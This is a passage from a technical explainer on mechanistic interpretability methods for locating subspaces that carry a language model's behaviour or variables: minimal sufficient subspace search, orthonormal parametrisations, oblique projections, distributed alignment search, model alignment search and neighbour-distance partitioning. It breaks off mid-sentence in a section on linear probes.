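The starting point also matters. When Kean and Boix-Adsera drew the initial V from an ordinary Gaussian distribution, the loss stayed at ln 2, about 0.69, at most layers. This is the divergence between a model that is certain of its answer and one that gives 1 and 2 equal probability, so the search had narrowed the answer to those two digits without distinguishing between them. The search no longer got stuck when they drew the initial V from random directions within the 2,048 principal components along which the layer's activations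 vary most.

The toy network suggests a reason. If u is exactly perpendicular to the diagonal, the average gradient is zero and the search never moves. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so a search starting there would typically have an initial gradient about 32 times smaller than one starting from the first coordinate axis. Restricting the start to directions with more variation should give the optimiser a larger initial gradient, and it can still leave those directions afterwards.

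Even this start failed at layers 6 to 14 of Qwen3-8B, where the loss again stalled near ln 2 at every rank tested. From layer 6 onwards, one coordinate of the residual stream carries 99.98% of the variance around μ, and a second is 830 times the size of a typical coordinate. Both take their large values mainly at a few positions, especially the first token. Tilting the subspace slightly towards either coordinate changes the retained activation greatly, which probably makes the loss very steep in one direction and almost flat in the others.

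Kean and Boix-Adsera solved this by fixing some of the large coordinates inside the subspace and learning only the remaining directions, perpendicular to the fixed ones. They counted the fixed coordinates towards the rank. At layer 6, the loss fell from about 0.67 to 0.26 with one fixed coordinate and to 0.0034 with two. Fixing four or eight gave no further gain. A stalled search is therefore weak evidence that a rank is too small. The other model in the study, Google's open model Gemma-4-12B, has no comparable coordinate and didn't need any fixed.

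They ran the search at 15 depths in each model, with a range of ranks and several random seeds. The loss on a single batch is noisy, and late in training it could differ tenfold between neighbouring steps. To compare settings, they took the median loss over the last five logged steps and averaged these medians across seeds. They then used held-out accuracy to choose the smallest rank. For the ablation test they reused the subspace learned for retention, so it was never trained to be necessary.

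### Why the learned map has to be a projection

If the training loop replaced UUᵀ with an arbitrary matrix M of rank k, M could preserve the network's output while reading only from a coordinate that the network ignores. In the earlier example where every activation is s(1, 1, 1) and f(h) = h₁ + h₂, M could double the third coordinate and write it into the first. The edited activation would be (2s, 0, 0), which gives the correct output of 2s, but only because M moved the information to where the later layers can use it. A projection that keeps only the third coordinate gives an output of 0, so it correctly fails the test.

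When the columns of U are orthonormal, UUᵀ leaves every vector inside the subspace unchanged and maps every vector perpendicular to it to zero. Without this constraint, UUᵀ can amplify vectors. A single column of length 2 makes it multiply that column's direction by 4, and two identical unit columns make it multiply their direction by 2. An optimiser could use this to amplify a weak signal until it determined the output, even though the intact network might barely respond to that signal. *ORCA* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, imposes orthonormality to guarantee a projection onto a subspace instead of an arbitrary linear combination, and reports that the constraint also stabilises training.

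The edit must write back along the directions it reads from, and orthonormal columns alone don't guarantee this. If U and W both have orthonormal columns, the matrix WUᵀ can still read from one subspace and write into another. Such maps occur in model stitching, which feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained stitching maps, each a matrix with orthonormal rows times a single scaling factor, and found that they could draw on directions that have no effect on the first network's behaviour. A successful stitch therefore doesn't show that the first network uses the information the map transfers.

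The subspace must also stay the same for every input. If it could change with the input, a sufficiency test would be trivial, because the line through a single activation is always sufficient for that activation. *ORCA* uses a small network to select the subspace from the prompt, which suits its purpose of supplying an extra training signal.

### Only the span matters

The loss depends on U only through UUᵀ, which is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace, so the loss does not favour any of them. QR fixes the basis arbitrarily, by making the first column of U parallel to the first column of V. A different random start can therefore produce the same subspace with a different basis.

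For k = 2 and d = 4,096, V has 8,192 entries. Its two columns must be perpendicular and have length one, which imposes three conditions and leaves 8,189 free parameters. One of these is the angle of the axes within the plane, which doesn't change the plane, so the other 8,188 determine it. In general, a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) free parameters.

Kean and Boix-Adsera found a plane at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B. A researcher cannot conclude from the loss that the plane's first axis represents validity and its second something else. Identifying meaningful directions inside the plane requires further evidence, such as interventions on one direction at a time.

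Comparisons between training runs should also use whole subspaces. A common measure of overlap is trace(P₁P₂)/k, which is 1 when two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, it averages about 0.0005. Low overlap between successful runs would show that they found different solutions. This can happen in the small networks where Functional Component Analysis found several perpendicular sufficient projections.

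Sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few directions from a large learned dictionary, can learn different directions when retrained from a different seed. In tests with known true features, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features confined to a low-rank subspace did not reliably reappear across seeds. The paper therefore also measures how well the main subspace from one run accounts for the features of another.

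### Keeping the columns orthonormal

An ordinary gradient step on U would leave its columns slightly too long and no longer perpendicular. Several methods prevent or correct this.

| Method | How it gives an orthonormal basis | Approximate cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| QR decomposition | Factor V = UR, with R upper triangular, and keep U | dk² |
| Householder reflections | Multiply k matrices of the form I − 2vvᵀ, with v of length one, and keep k columns | dk² |
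| Cayley transform | Keep k columns of (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, where Aᵀ = −A | d³ |
| Matrix exponential | Keep k columns of exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, where Aᵀ = −A | d³, with a larger constant |
| Stiefel-manifold step | Move U along the allowed part of the gradient, then restore it with QR | dk² |
| Soft penalty | Add λ‖UᵀU − I‖² to the loss | dk² |

For k = 2 and d = 4,096, dk² is about 16,000 and d³ is about 69 billion. The methods that scale as dk² therefore add almost nothing to the computation needed to run the network.

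QR fails when the columns of V are linearly dependent, since they then span fewer than k dimensions. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.linalg.qr* may then produce a wrong result and gradient without any error message. *ORCA* normalises the columns and adds a little noise before the decomposition to guard against this. The sign of each column of U can also differ between machines, but this is harmless because (−u)(−u)ᵀ = uuᵀ.

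Learning also slows down gradually as V's columns get longer. When k = 1, scaling V doesn't change the subspace, so the gradient is perpendicular to V. Each step of plain gradient descent then makes V longer, and a step of the same size turns a longer column through a smaller angle. Normalising the columns from time to time prevents this slowdown.

A Householder matrix, I − 2vvᵀ, reflects space in the hyperplane perpendicular to v, a vector scaled to unit length. A product of these reflections is orthogonal whatever values the optimiser gives the vectors, provided none is zero. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann et al., 2025) used this construction to learn subspaces in small transformers trained on algebra problems. Random reflections start the search close to the first k coordinate axes, though there is no particular reason to start there. This happens because the first column of I −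 2vvᵀ is (1, 0, …, 0) − 2v₁v, and a random unit vector in many dimensions has a tiny first entry v₁. Choosing the initial basis first and then computing the reflections that produce it avoids this.

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both build a rotation from a skew-symmetric matrix (one that changes sign when transposed). According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, both methods often converge faster than Householder reflections but take longer to compute for very thin matrices. A 4,096 × 2 basis is very thin, and PyTorch uses Householder reflections by default for real matrices that aren't square. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) used this PyTorch function to learn its projections.

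The overhead comes from working with a full d × d matrix. The Cayley map pads a thin matrix with zeros until it is square, transforms the whole matrix and keeps k columns, according to Debian's copy of PyTorch's *parametrizations.py*. By default, PyTorch also stores another d × d matrix to help convergence, which takes about 67 megabytes at d = 4,096 in 32-bit precision.

The Cayley transform can't produce a rotation with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn in a plane. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) mention this limit in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, and their software uses the matrix exponential by default because it can produce every rotation. The limit doesn't exclude any subspace from the search, because turns of at most 90 degrees can carry any subspace onto any other of the same dimension. But reaching a subspace at 90 degrees to the starting one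 requires large entries in A, and the same change in A then produces a smaller turn than it did at the start.

The Stiefel manifold is the set of all d × k matrices with orthonormal columns. Optimising on it means updating U directly instead of updating an unconstrained matrix from which U is computed. If G is the gradient with respect to U, then (I − UUᵀ)G is the part that turns the subspace. The optimiser uses this part to take a step, then uses QR decomposition to make the columns of U orthonormal again. Optimisers such as Adam also have to project their running average of past gradients at each step, because those gradients were perpendicular to earlier subspaces and may not be perpendicular to the current one.

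A soft penalty is the easiest method to program, but *Orthogonal Linear Layers in PyTorch* notes that it adds computation without enforcing orthogonality. Suppose k = 1, UUᵀ multiplies the retained direction by q, and the rest of the loss falls by c for each unit increase in q. The total λ(q − 1)² − cq is lowest at q = 1 + c/(2λ), so the basis always amplifies the direction a little when this lowers the rest of the loss. A very large λ shrinks the excess but makes the penalty dominate the gradient. If a researcher uses a penalty, the final test should apply an exact projection onto the learned span.

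### Orthogonal and oblique projections

The projection UUᵀ assumes that the directions to discard are the ones perpendicular to the directions to keep. An oblique projection drops this assumption. It has the form

P = U(WᵀU)⁻¹Wᵀ,

where the columns of U span the part to keep and the edit discards everything perpendicular to the columns of W. The orthogonal projection is the case W = U. An oblique projection has 2k(d − k) free parameters, twice as many, because the researcher has to choose both what to keep and what to discard.

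Suppose an activation (h₁, h₂) equals a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), where a and b are independent, and the later layers compute a as h₁ − h₂. An orthogonal projection onto the first axis gives (a + b, 0), so the later layers compute a + b instead of a. An oblique projection onto the same axis that removes the part along (1, 1) gives (a, 0), so they compute a correctly.

The difference also matters when separating two functions. If the later layers read b from h₂, an ablation that leaves b unchanged must remove the direction (1, 0), and one that leaves a unchanged must remove (1, 1). These directions aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can make both of them axes.

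Saha and colleagues found a case like this in recurrent networks with 256 units. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal determined which one they had to report. Saha and colleagues looked for two subspaces such that ablating each would damage only its own task. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if this is negative. With perpendicular subspaces, the score was close to zero at every size from 2 to 50 dimensions. With oblique subspaces of 15 dimensions, it averaged 0.277 over ten networks. Ablating the motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%.

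An oblique split has more freedom than a perpendicular one, so it could create a separation that the network lacks. Saha and colleagues tested this with random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned maps. The random maps scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010, so the separation depends on something in the networks. But oblique projections aren't always needed. In networks trained on 11 tasks at once, with softplus activation functions, one pair of unrelated tasks scored 0.73 with perpendicular subspaces and 0.70 with oblique ones. With tanh, the same pair scored 0.37 with perpendicular subspaces and 0.47 with oblique ones.

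An oblique projection can also lengthen a vector, by a factor of up to 1/sin θ when the kept line lies at an angle θ to the discarded directions. This bound is 10 at about 5.7 degrees. Saha and colleagues limited the lengthening with a penalty on the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the map stretches a vector.

Oblique projections also make the location of the kept subspace largely arbitrary. For f(h) = h₁ + h₂, an oblique projection can keep the first axis and discard the parts along (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This turns h into (h₁ + h₂, 0, 0), which gives the correct output for every activation. The first axis therefore passes, though it fails under orthogonal retention. Here the function determines which directions an edit may discard, and the kept line can be any line outside that set. The smallest dimension is one in either case.

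Requiring the two parts to be perpendicular selects a single line, but which line depends on the scale of the coordinates. Doubling the second coordinate and halving the weights that read it would leave the network's behavior unchanged. In the new coordinates, the function would be h₁ + h₂/2, and orthogonal retention would pick the line along (1, 1/2). In the old coordinates, that line runs along (1, 1/4) instead of (1, 1). The orthogonal choice is reasonable for a residual stream, which has a natural scale, partly because the network divides by the vector's length. The location of a minimal subspace still depends on this choice, although the minimal dimension does not in this exact case.

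### What the loss compares

Minimizing the MVS loss makes the retained network imitate the intact one, including its mistakes, so it requires no correct answers. Training on correct labels can give a different subspace. Suppose the intact network gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. A subspace that reproduces these probabilities has a divergence of zero, while one that reverses them has a divergence of 0.83. The usual loss for labels, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, is 1.61 for the first subspace and 0.22 for the second. Training on labels would therefore favor the second subspace, which corrects the network's mistake.

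This makes little difference for the logic prompts, because the intact models answer about 97 to 99% of them correctly. It would matter more on PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction that Kean and Boix-Adsera used as a control. Qwen3-8B gets only 73.6% of the items right, so on about a quarter of them, fitting to labels would train the subspace to produce an answer that the network doesn't give. Such a subspace could help improve the model, but it would be a poor guide to how the model reaches its own answers.

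Matching the full distribution also has a drawback, because the subspace has to carry everything that affects the next token. This includes the instruction to answer with 1 or 2, which the neutral reference value doesn't supply. The loss doesn't distinguish a subspace for judging arguments from one that only controls which of the two digits the model outputs. At the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B, Kean and Boix-Adsera found signs that the subspace only controls the digit.

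When the target is one internal variable, the loss can instead use the answer the network should give after an interchange intervention. Todd and colleagues trained their subspaces to maximize the probability of this answer. Unlike MVS, this method requires a hypothesis about the variable.

A third option is to train a new readout on the subspace and ignore the later layers during the search. For their recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues learned the subspaces together with linear readouts that predicted the correct output for each task. This takes less compute because no gradient passes through the rest of the network, but the new readout can use information that the network never uses. For the vision and language models, they used pairs of inputs that shared one property, such as content or style, and learned a subspace for that property in which the members of each pair were close together.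 They then checked whether an input's nearest neighbours in that subspace shared the property. This check gives evidence about how the activations are arranged, but not about what later layers do with them.

In the motion and colour networks, regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence and another for colour, each accounting for about three quarters of the variance, but ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues therefore judged their learned subspaces in these networks by ablating them at every time step while the network ran, using the network's original output weights instead of the trained readouts.

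## How is the subspace that carries one variable found?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the subspace that carries one intermediate variable. For example, a network adding three numbers might first add two of them and store the partial sum. The researcher has to name the variable in advance, and gradient descent then searches for the subspace that carries it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". The retention test, by contrast, checks whether a subspace is enough for a whole behaviour and doesn't identify intermediate variables.

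### Swapping a partial sum

DAS starts from a causal model, which is a small program that computes each variable from others by a fixed rule. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of addition that first computes s = a + b and then outputs s + c. For a base input of (1, 2, 3), the model outputs 6. For a source input of (4, 5, 6), s is 9 and the output is 15. If a researcher runs the model on the base input but sets s to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Neither input gives 12 by itself, so if a network also outputs 12 after a matching swap, that is evidence that it holds a + b separately from c.

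The matching swap in the network is an interchange intervention. DAS uses an orthogonal matrix R to rotate both activations, replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, and rotates the result back with R⁻¹. If the columns of U are the k directions that R turns into those coordinates, the whole edit is

h_base → h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value. Suppose a toy network has the activation h = (a, b, c) and its later layers output h₁ + h₂ + h₃. For the two inputs above, different subspaces give the following results.

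| Subspace swapped | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (4, 2, 3) | 9 |
| Line along (1, 1, 0) | (4, 5, 3) | 12 |
| Plane of the first two coordinates | (4, 5, 3) | 12 |
| Line along (1, 1, 1) | (4, 5, 6) | 15 |

Along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the base activation has coordinate 3/√2 and the source has 9/√2, so the swap adds 3 to each of the first two numbers. If the source were (5, 4, 6), the swap would still give (4, 5, 3), which matches the source in the sum of a and b but not in their individual values.

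To find such a line in a real network, the researcher draws many pairs of inputs and uses the causal model to work out the answer that each swap should produce. These answers serve as training labels. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network's output match them. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same answer:

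IIA = (number of swaps with matching answers) / (number of swaps tested).

The score needs a baseline, because an edit that does nothing is correct whenever the base and source have the same value of the variable. For a + b with random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of pairs. For a yes-or-no variable that flips the answer, it happens in half of pairs if both values are equally common. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction*.

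The researcher also has to choose k, the size of the subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each size and keeps the best one. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training.

### How the method developed

Geiger and colleagues (2021) listed places in a network where a variable might be, swapped the whole representation at each place without learning a rotation, and checked the result. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) then used swaps to train the network itself to respond to them as a chosen causal model does. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, which reuses this training objective but freezes the network and trains the rotation.

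That paper uses a network with two hidden neurons to show why the rotation matters. The network outputs "true" when both inputs are 1, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first input variable to its source value should change the answer to "true", which requires an output above zero. Replacing the first neuron's value with its source value gives −0.26, so the answer stays "false". Replacing the value along the direction (cos 20°, sin 20°), which carries the first input alone, gives 0.08, so the answer changes to "true".

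Geiger and colleagues also trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Their causal model has one variable for whether the objects in the first pair are equal and another for the second. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best alignment with groups of neurons that an exhaustive search found scored 0.60, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

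The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions for each variable, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. This shows that the variables can be separated, but not that each fits in a few dimensions. The score of 0.97 with two dimensions per variable is better evidence of that. By the third layer, the score had fallen to about 0.5, which is chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two judgements into an answer and there were no longer two variables to swap.

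The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues places DAS within a general theory of causal abstraction. A causal model is an exact abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the model's variables always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the model. IIA is a graded version of this condition that compares only the outputs. The theory allows any reversible transformation of the activations, and DAS is the case where the transformation is an orthogonal matrix.

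This restriction can make the search miss a variable. Suppose the activation is a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), as in the earlier oblique projection example, but the later layers output h₁, which equals a + b. Then no line passes the swap test for a. Swapping the line along a unit vector u changes the output by u₁²Δ₁ + u₁u₂Δ₂, where Δ is the difference between the source and base activations. Since a = h₁ − h₂, the required change is Δ₁ − Δ₂. This would need u₁² = 1 and u₁u₂ = −1, which is impossible for a unit vector. Swapping the whole plane also fails, because it replaces b too, but an oblique projection would succeed. A low IIA can therefore mean that the variable's direction isn't perpendicular to those of the other variables, even though the network uses the variable. Geiger and colleagues also expect that some variables will need nonlinear transformations, and they cite the "onion" representations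 that other researchers found in simple recurrent networks.

### A subspace can carry more than the named variable

In the table above, the plane of the first two coordinates scores as high as the line along (1, 1, 0), but it holds a and b separately, not just their sum. This extra information doesn't lower IIA, because replacing a and b also replaces a + b. The size of the subspace therefore matters as well as the score when the claim is about one variable.

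Geiger and colleagues tested for extra information by learning a second rotation inside the subspace they had found. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding a negation reverses such relations. In layer 9, DAS found a subspace for the relation between the two words with an IIA of 1.00. Within that subspace, the second search found a smaller one that carried the identity of a word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace that seemed to represent the relation therefore largely stored the two words.

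In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same test gave 0.50 to 0.51. Its subspace for equality apparently didn't contain the identity of the first object in any form that a rotation could isolate.

### One variable or the whole behaviour

The DAS edit, h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base), is the same as retention applied to the source activation with the base activation as the reference value μ. The two differ in which answer counts as correct. In the toy example, retention has to reproduce the network's answer to the source input, which is 15, but DAS has to produce the mixed answer of 12, because c should still come from the base. DAS therefore needs a causal model to supply its labels, unlike the method of Kean and Boix-Adsera.

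In the toy network, one line passes only the swap test and another passes only the retention test. The line along (1, 1, 0) passes the swap test for a + b. But retaining only that line for the input (1, 2, 3), with zero as the reference, gives (1.5, 1.5, 0) and an output of 3 instead of 6. Using the average as the reference would give the correct output only on inputs where c equals its average. The line along (1, 1, 1) passes the retention test on every input. For example, (1, 2, 3) becomes (2, 2, 2), and the output is still 6. Swapping this line gives 15, so it fails the swap test for a + b.

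Enlarging a subspace also affects the tests differently. If a subspace is exactly sufficient on every activation, adding directions to it can't make it insufficient. But adding the third coordinate to the line along (1, 1, 0) makes the swap fail, because it then transfers c as well as a + b. The whole activation space is always sufficient but almost never carries just one variable.

Together, the subspaces for a + b and c form a plane that is sufficient for the behaviour, but the smallest sufficient subspace has only one dimension and carries only the total. A researcher who first finds a minimal sufficient subspace and then looks inside it for intermediate variables may therefore find none, even when the full activation contains them.

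A similar split appears in a trained language model. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They swapped 256-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream across all six token positions, which together have 4,608 dimensions. For a variable holding the complete sum, IIA was perfect at every layer. The correct answer after this swap is the source's answer, so the result shows that 256 dimensions are sufficient for the behaviour when the reference value comes from another input.

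Swaps were less accurate for the variables that represent parts of the sum. The three separate numbers could be swapped accurately up to layer 4. Between layers 4 and 11, swapping the sum of the first two numbers was only partly accurate, though more accurate than swapping the sum of either other pair. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this to the order of reading, since the model can attend to the first number while processing the second, but not yet to the third. At layer 11, only the complete sum could be swapped. So the sufficiency result was the same at every layer, even though the network's intermediate variables changed.

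A middling IIA is hard to interpret because IIA is an average over inputs. The network may represent a variable poorly on every input, or well on some inputs and not at all on others. Pîslar and colleagues favour the second explanation for the middle layers, so they let the causal model depend on the input. Each input can then have its own order of addition or no intermediate variable.

### Competing hypotheses

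A high IIA is evidence for one causal model over another only if the two predict different answers. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) designed their swaps to meet this condition in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. They gave language models short passages in which, for example, a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", and then asked for the technician's pronoun. A model should answer "they" if it links each pronoun to the person it refers to, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it relies on a stereotype about technicians.

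Boundless DAS, applied at a range of layers, found a subspace for each of the three mechanisms in all six models searched. The best scores ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. But the highest score on a dataset wasn't always for the mechanism it was meant to isolate. On the dataset for linking pronouns to owners, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.93 for that mechanism, 0.95 for recency and 1.00 for stereotype. Each score shows that a swap can control the answer as the hypothesis predicts, but not how much the model relies on that mechanism in ordinary use. A swap can even succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive.

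Trinley and colleagues then froze the learned rotations and applied each one to all three datasets. The rotations for ownership and stereotype tended to score high or low together, which suggests that their subspaces overlap. The rotation for recency behaved differently. A mixture of the three mechanisms accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the models' answers, but this mixture came from swapping the entire residual stream vector with no trained rotation, so the figure isn't evidence for the learned subspaces.

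### Swapping between two networks

Model Alignment Search (MAS), which Grant introduced in 2025, extends DAS to ask whether two networks represent the same information in interchangeable ways. It learns one matrix Q for each network, consisting of an orthogonal matrix multiplied by a single scaling factor. To move information from a source network s to a target network t, it makes the edit

h_t → Q_t⁻¹[(I − D)Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s],

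where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

For example, suppose one network stores a count n as (n, 0) and another stores it as (x, 2n), where x has no effect on the second network's output. Q₁ leaves the first network's activation unchanged, and Q₂ swaps the second network's coordinates and halves them. If the second network has x = 7 and a count of 5, Q₂ maps its activation from (7, 10) to (5, 3.5). Replacing the 5 with a count of 3 from the first network gives (3, 3.5), and undoing Q₂ gives (7, 6). The second network now stores a count of 3, and its x is unchanged.

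With two networks, training averages the loss over swaps from each network into the other and from each into itself. According to Grant, the swaps within a network discourage the subspace from including irrelevant directions. The reported score is the IIA of the worst swap direction, so two networks don't count as a match if swaps succeed only one way. MAS needs n matrices to compare n networks, while model stitching needs n(n − 1) because it learns a separate map for each ordered pair.

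The researcher can choose a specific variable, such as a count, or a single "full" variable that holds everything relevant to behaviour. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and then a trigger token, after which it must produce one response token per object and stop. Suppose the source network has read four objects and the trigger and has produced one response, so three responses remain. The base network has read two objects and no trigger. Swapping only the count should change the base network's count to three, but the network should still respond only after it reads the trigger. Swapping the full variable should make it produce three responses immediately, as the source network would.

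For the full variable, the correct answer after a swap is the source network's behaviour. Within a single network, the test is then the same as retention with another input's activation as the reference value. The cut is also complete in a recurrent network such as a GRU (gated recurrent unit), because all its information about earlier tokens passes through one hidden vector. So a subspace that scores perfectly there is sufficient for the rest of the sequence, at least on the inputs tested.

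Grant trained GRUs with 128-dimensional hidden vectors on this task to above 99.99% accuracy. A trial counted as correct after a swap only if the network predicted every predictable token. As few as four dimensions were enough to transfer the behaviour. DAS within one network and MAS between two networks did about equally well. Stitching was almost perfect with a map of rank 2. The task requires only a count and a record of whether the trigger has appeared, so two numbers could in principle be enough.

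The gap between four and two probably arises because MAS is a stricter test than stitching. Stitching overwrites the target's whole activation, so it needs to produce only one workable activation for each behaviour. MAS leaves the rest of the target's activation in place, so the inserted part has to work alongside whatever is already there. Grant cautions that MAS still can't guarantee that a swap excludes all irrelevant activity.

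Swaps between GRUs and two-layer transformers worked poorly when they covered the hidden state at only one position. Grant had expected this because earlier work showed that these transformers recompute the count from the previous tokens at each step instead of carrying it forward. Changing one position therefore leaves evidence for the old count at the others. A variant called Stepwise MAS makes the swap at every position up to a chosen point.

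Grant also compared GRUs trained on different number tasks. The number of responses was the number of objects modulo 4 in one task and the number of objects rounded to the nearest multiple of 3 in another. DAS could align the networks trained on these tasks and on the main task with a single number variable. But swapping that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swapping it within one network, so these networks represented the same causal variable differently.

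A further comparison used GRUs that carried out a series of additions and subtractions. The count from the main task was interchangeable with the number of operations remaining, but less so with the running total. This difference could be partly because the running total covers a wider range of values. Restricting it to values from 1 to 10, the same range as the number of operations remaining, improved the match considerably, but it was still worse than the match with the operations remaining.

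## Can the subspace be calculated without a search?

The subspace can be calculated without a search when the later layers compute a linear function of the activation, such as f(h) = h₁ + h₂. The gradient at any activation then spans the smallest sufficient subspace. The later layers of a trained network are rarely linear, so researchers who want to avoid a long search use approximations. They look at how the activations vary, fit a regression to a known quantity, average the output's derivatives, or combine variation with derivatives. Each method gives a candidate subspace, and researchers need an intervention to test whether it preserves the behaviour.

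### Principal components

The principal components of a set of activations are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and computing them takes only forward passes. If μ is the average activation, the components with nonzero variance span the difference h − μ for every activation h in the sample, so keeping all of them leaves the activations on those inputs unchanged.

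Choosing principal components by variance may not give the smallest sufficient subspace. Suppose three coordinates vary independently with variances of 1, 4 and 25, and the later layers compute h₁ + h₂. The top principal component is the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the output. A researcher who adds components in order of variance needs all three, although the single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is sufficient.

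Variance can be very uneven across coordinates in language models. One coordinate of Qwen3-8B carries 99.98% of the variance and would meet almost any variance cut-off by itself. But Kean and Boix-Adsera found that their successful subspaces at late layers overlap with the model's very large coordinates only as much as chance would predict. They suggest testing whether a few principal components, chosen for the task rather than for their variance, could match a learned subspace, which is still an open question.

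### Partitioning the space by neighbour distances

Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) also uses only the activations, but it divides the whole space into perpendicular subspaces. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) assume that features come in groups, with at most one feature from each group present at a time. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "a" but not both, while the topic of the text varies mostly independently of it. Activations projected onto a subspace that holds one group fall along a few lines, so each has a close neighbour. Neighbours are further away in a subspace that mixes groups, because the projections spread over many combinations of features.

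NDM therefore learns an orthogonal matrix that rotates the activations so as to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated activation n that lies in subspace s, and n* is its nearest neighbour within that subspace. To set the sizes, the algorithm starts with small subspaces of equal dimension and estimates the mutual information between pairs of them, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It merges any pair above a threshold and continues until none is left. This is still gradient descent, but it never runs the later layers and needs no task.

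Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 small, using two tasks whose handling by the model had been traced in earlier work. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the previous token, and swapped one subspace at a time. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effect was spread across the subspaces. It is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 when a single subspace has nearly all of it. NDM averaged 0.71 over five tests. Clusters of sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.56, principal components 0.38 or 0.32 depending on how they were grouped, and random rotations 0.21. The NDM average is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the settings that scored best on these same tests.

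They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the start of the same sentence. The model could copy "Literature" or recall "Physics", and it copied about 60% of the time. They then swapped in a 256-dimensional subspace from each of two altered prompts. The first prompt used a made-up name instead of Planck's throughout, so there was nothing to recall, and the swap made the model copy every time. The second used the made-up name only in the first mention, which should prevent copying, and the swap did not change how often the model recalled "Physics". A different subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected copying instead.

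These subspaces are far larger than the two-dimensional one for logic in Qwen3-8B. NDM starts merging from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a variable that needs only one or two. Its objective also doesn't test whether a subspace is sufficient for any behaviour.

### Features of the activations or of the network?

A more basic objection applies to both methods. A pattern in the activations may come from the data and play no part in the network's computation. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The curve will still show up in the activations, and a method that uses only the activations can't show that the network ignores it.

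The opposite error is also possible. Suppose ten hidden neurons each apply a simple nonlinear function to a number x, and the output is a weighted sum of their values, w·h, that approximates x². Here h is the vector of the ten values. The output depends only on the component of h along w, but the spread of the values doesn't single out that direction, so principal components will generally miss it. The gradient of the output with respect to h does identify it, because it equals w at every activation.

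Interventions can separate the directions that matter from the ones that don't, but then the evidence about use comes from the interventions. The activations at a complete cut contain everything the later layers receive, but this is equally true in the original coordinates, so it doesn't help a researcher choose among directions. Huang and Hahn's results give a better reason to look at the activations. They found their partition without using the later layers, and it still did much better than a random partition at separating variables that GPT-2 uses. The structure of the activations and the structure of the computation evidently overlap in that model, though nothing guarantees that they will in another.

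### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a chosen quantity from the activations, so it can ignore variation unrelated to that quantity. But intervening along the direction of an ordinary least-squares probe can have almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues found this for birth years in Llama-2-7B and explain it with a formula for the probe's weights.

Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, and ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component v. The solution is

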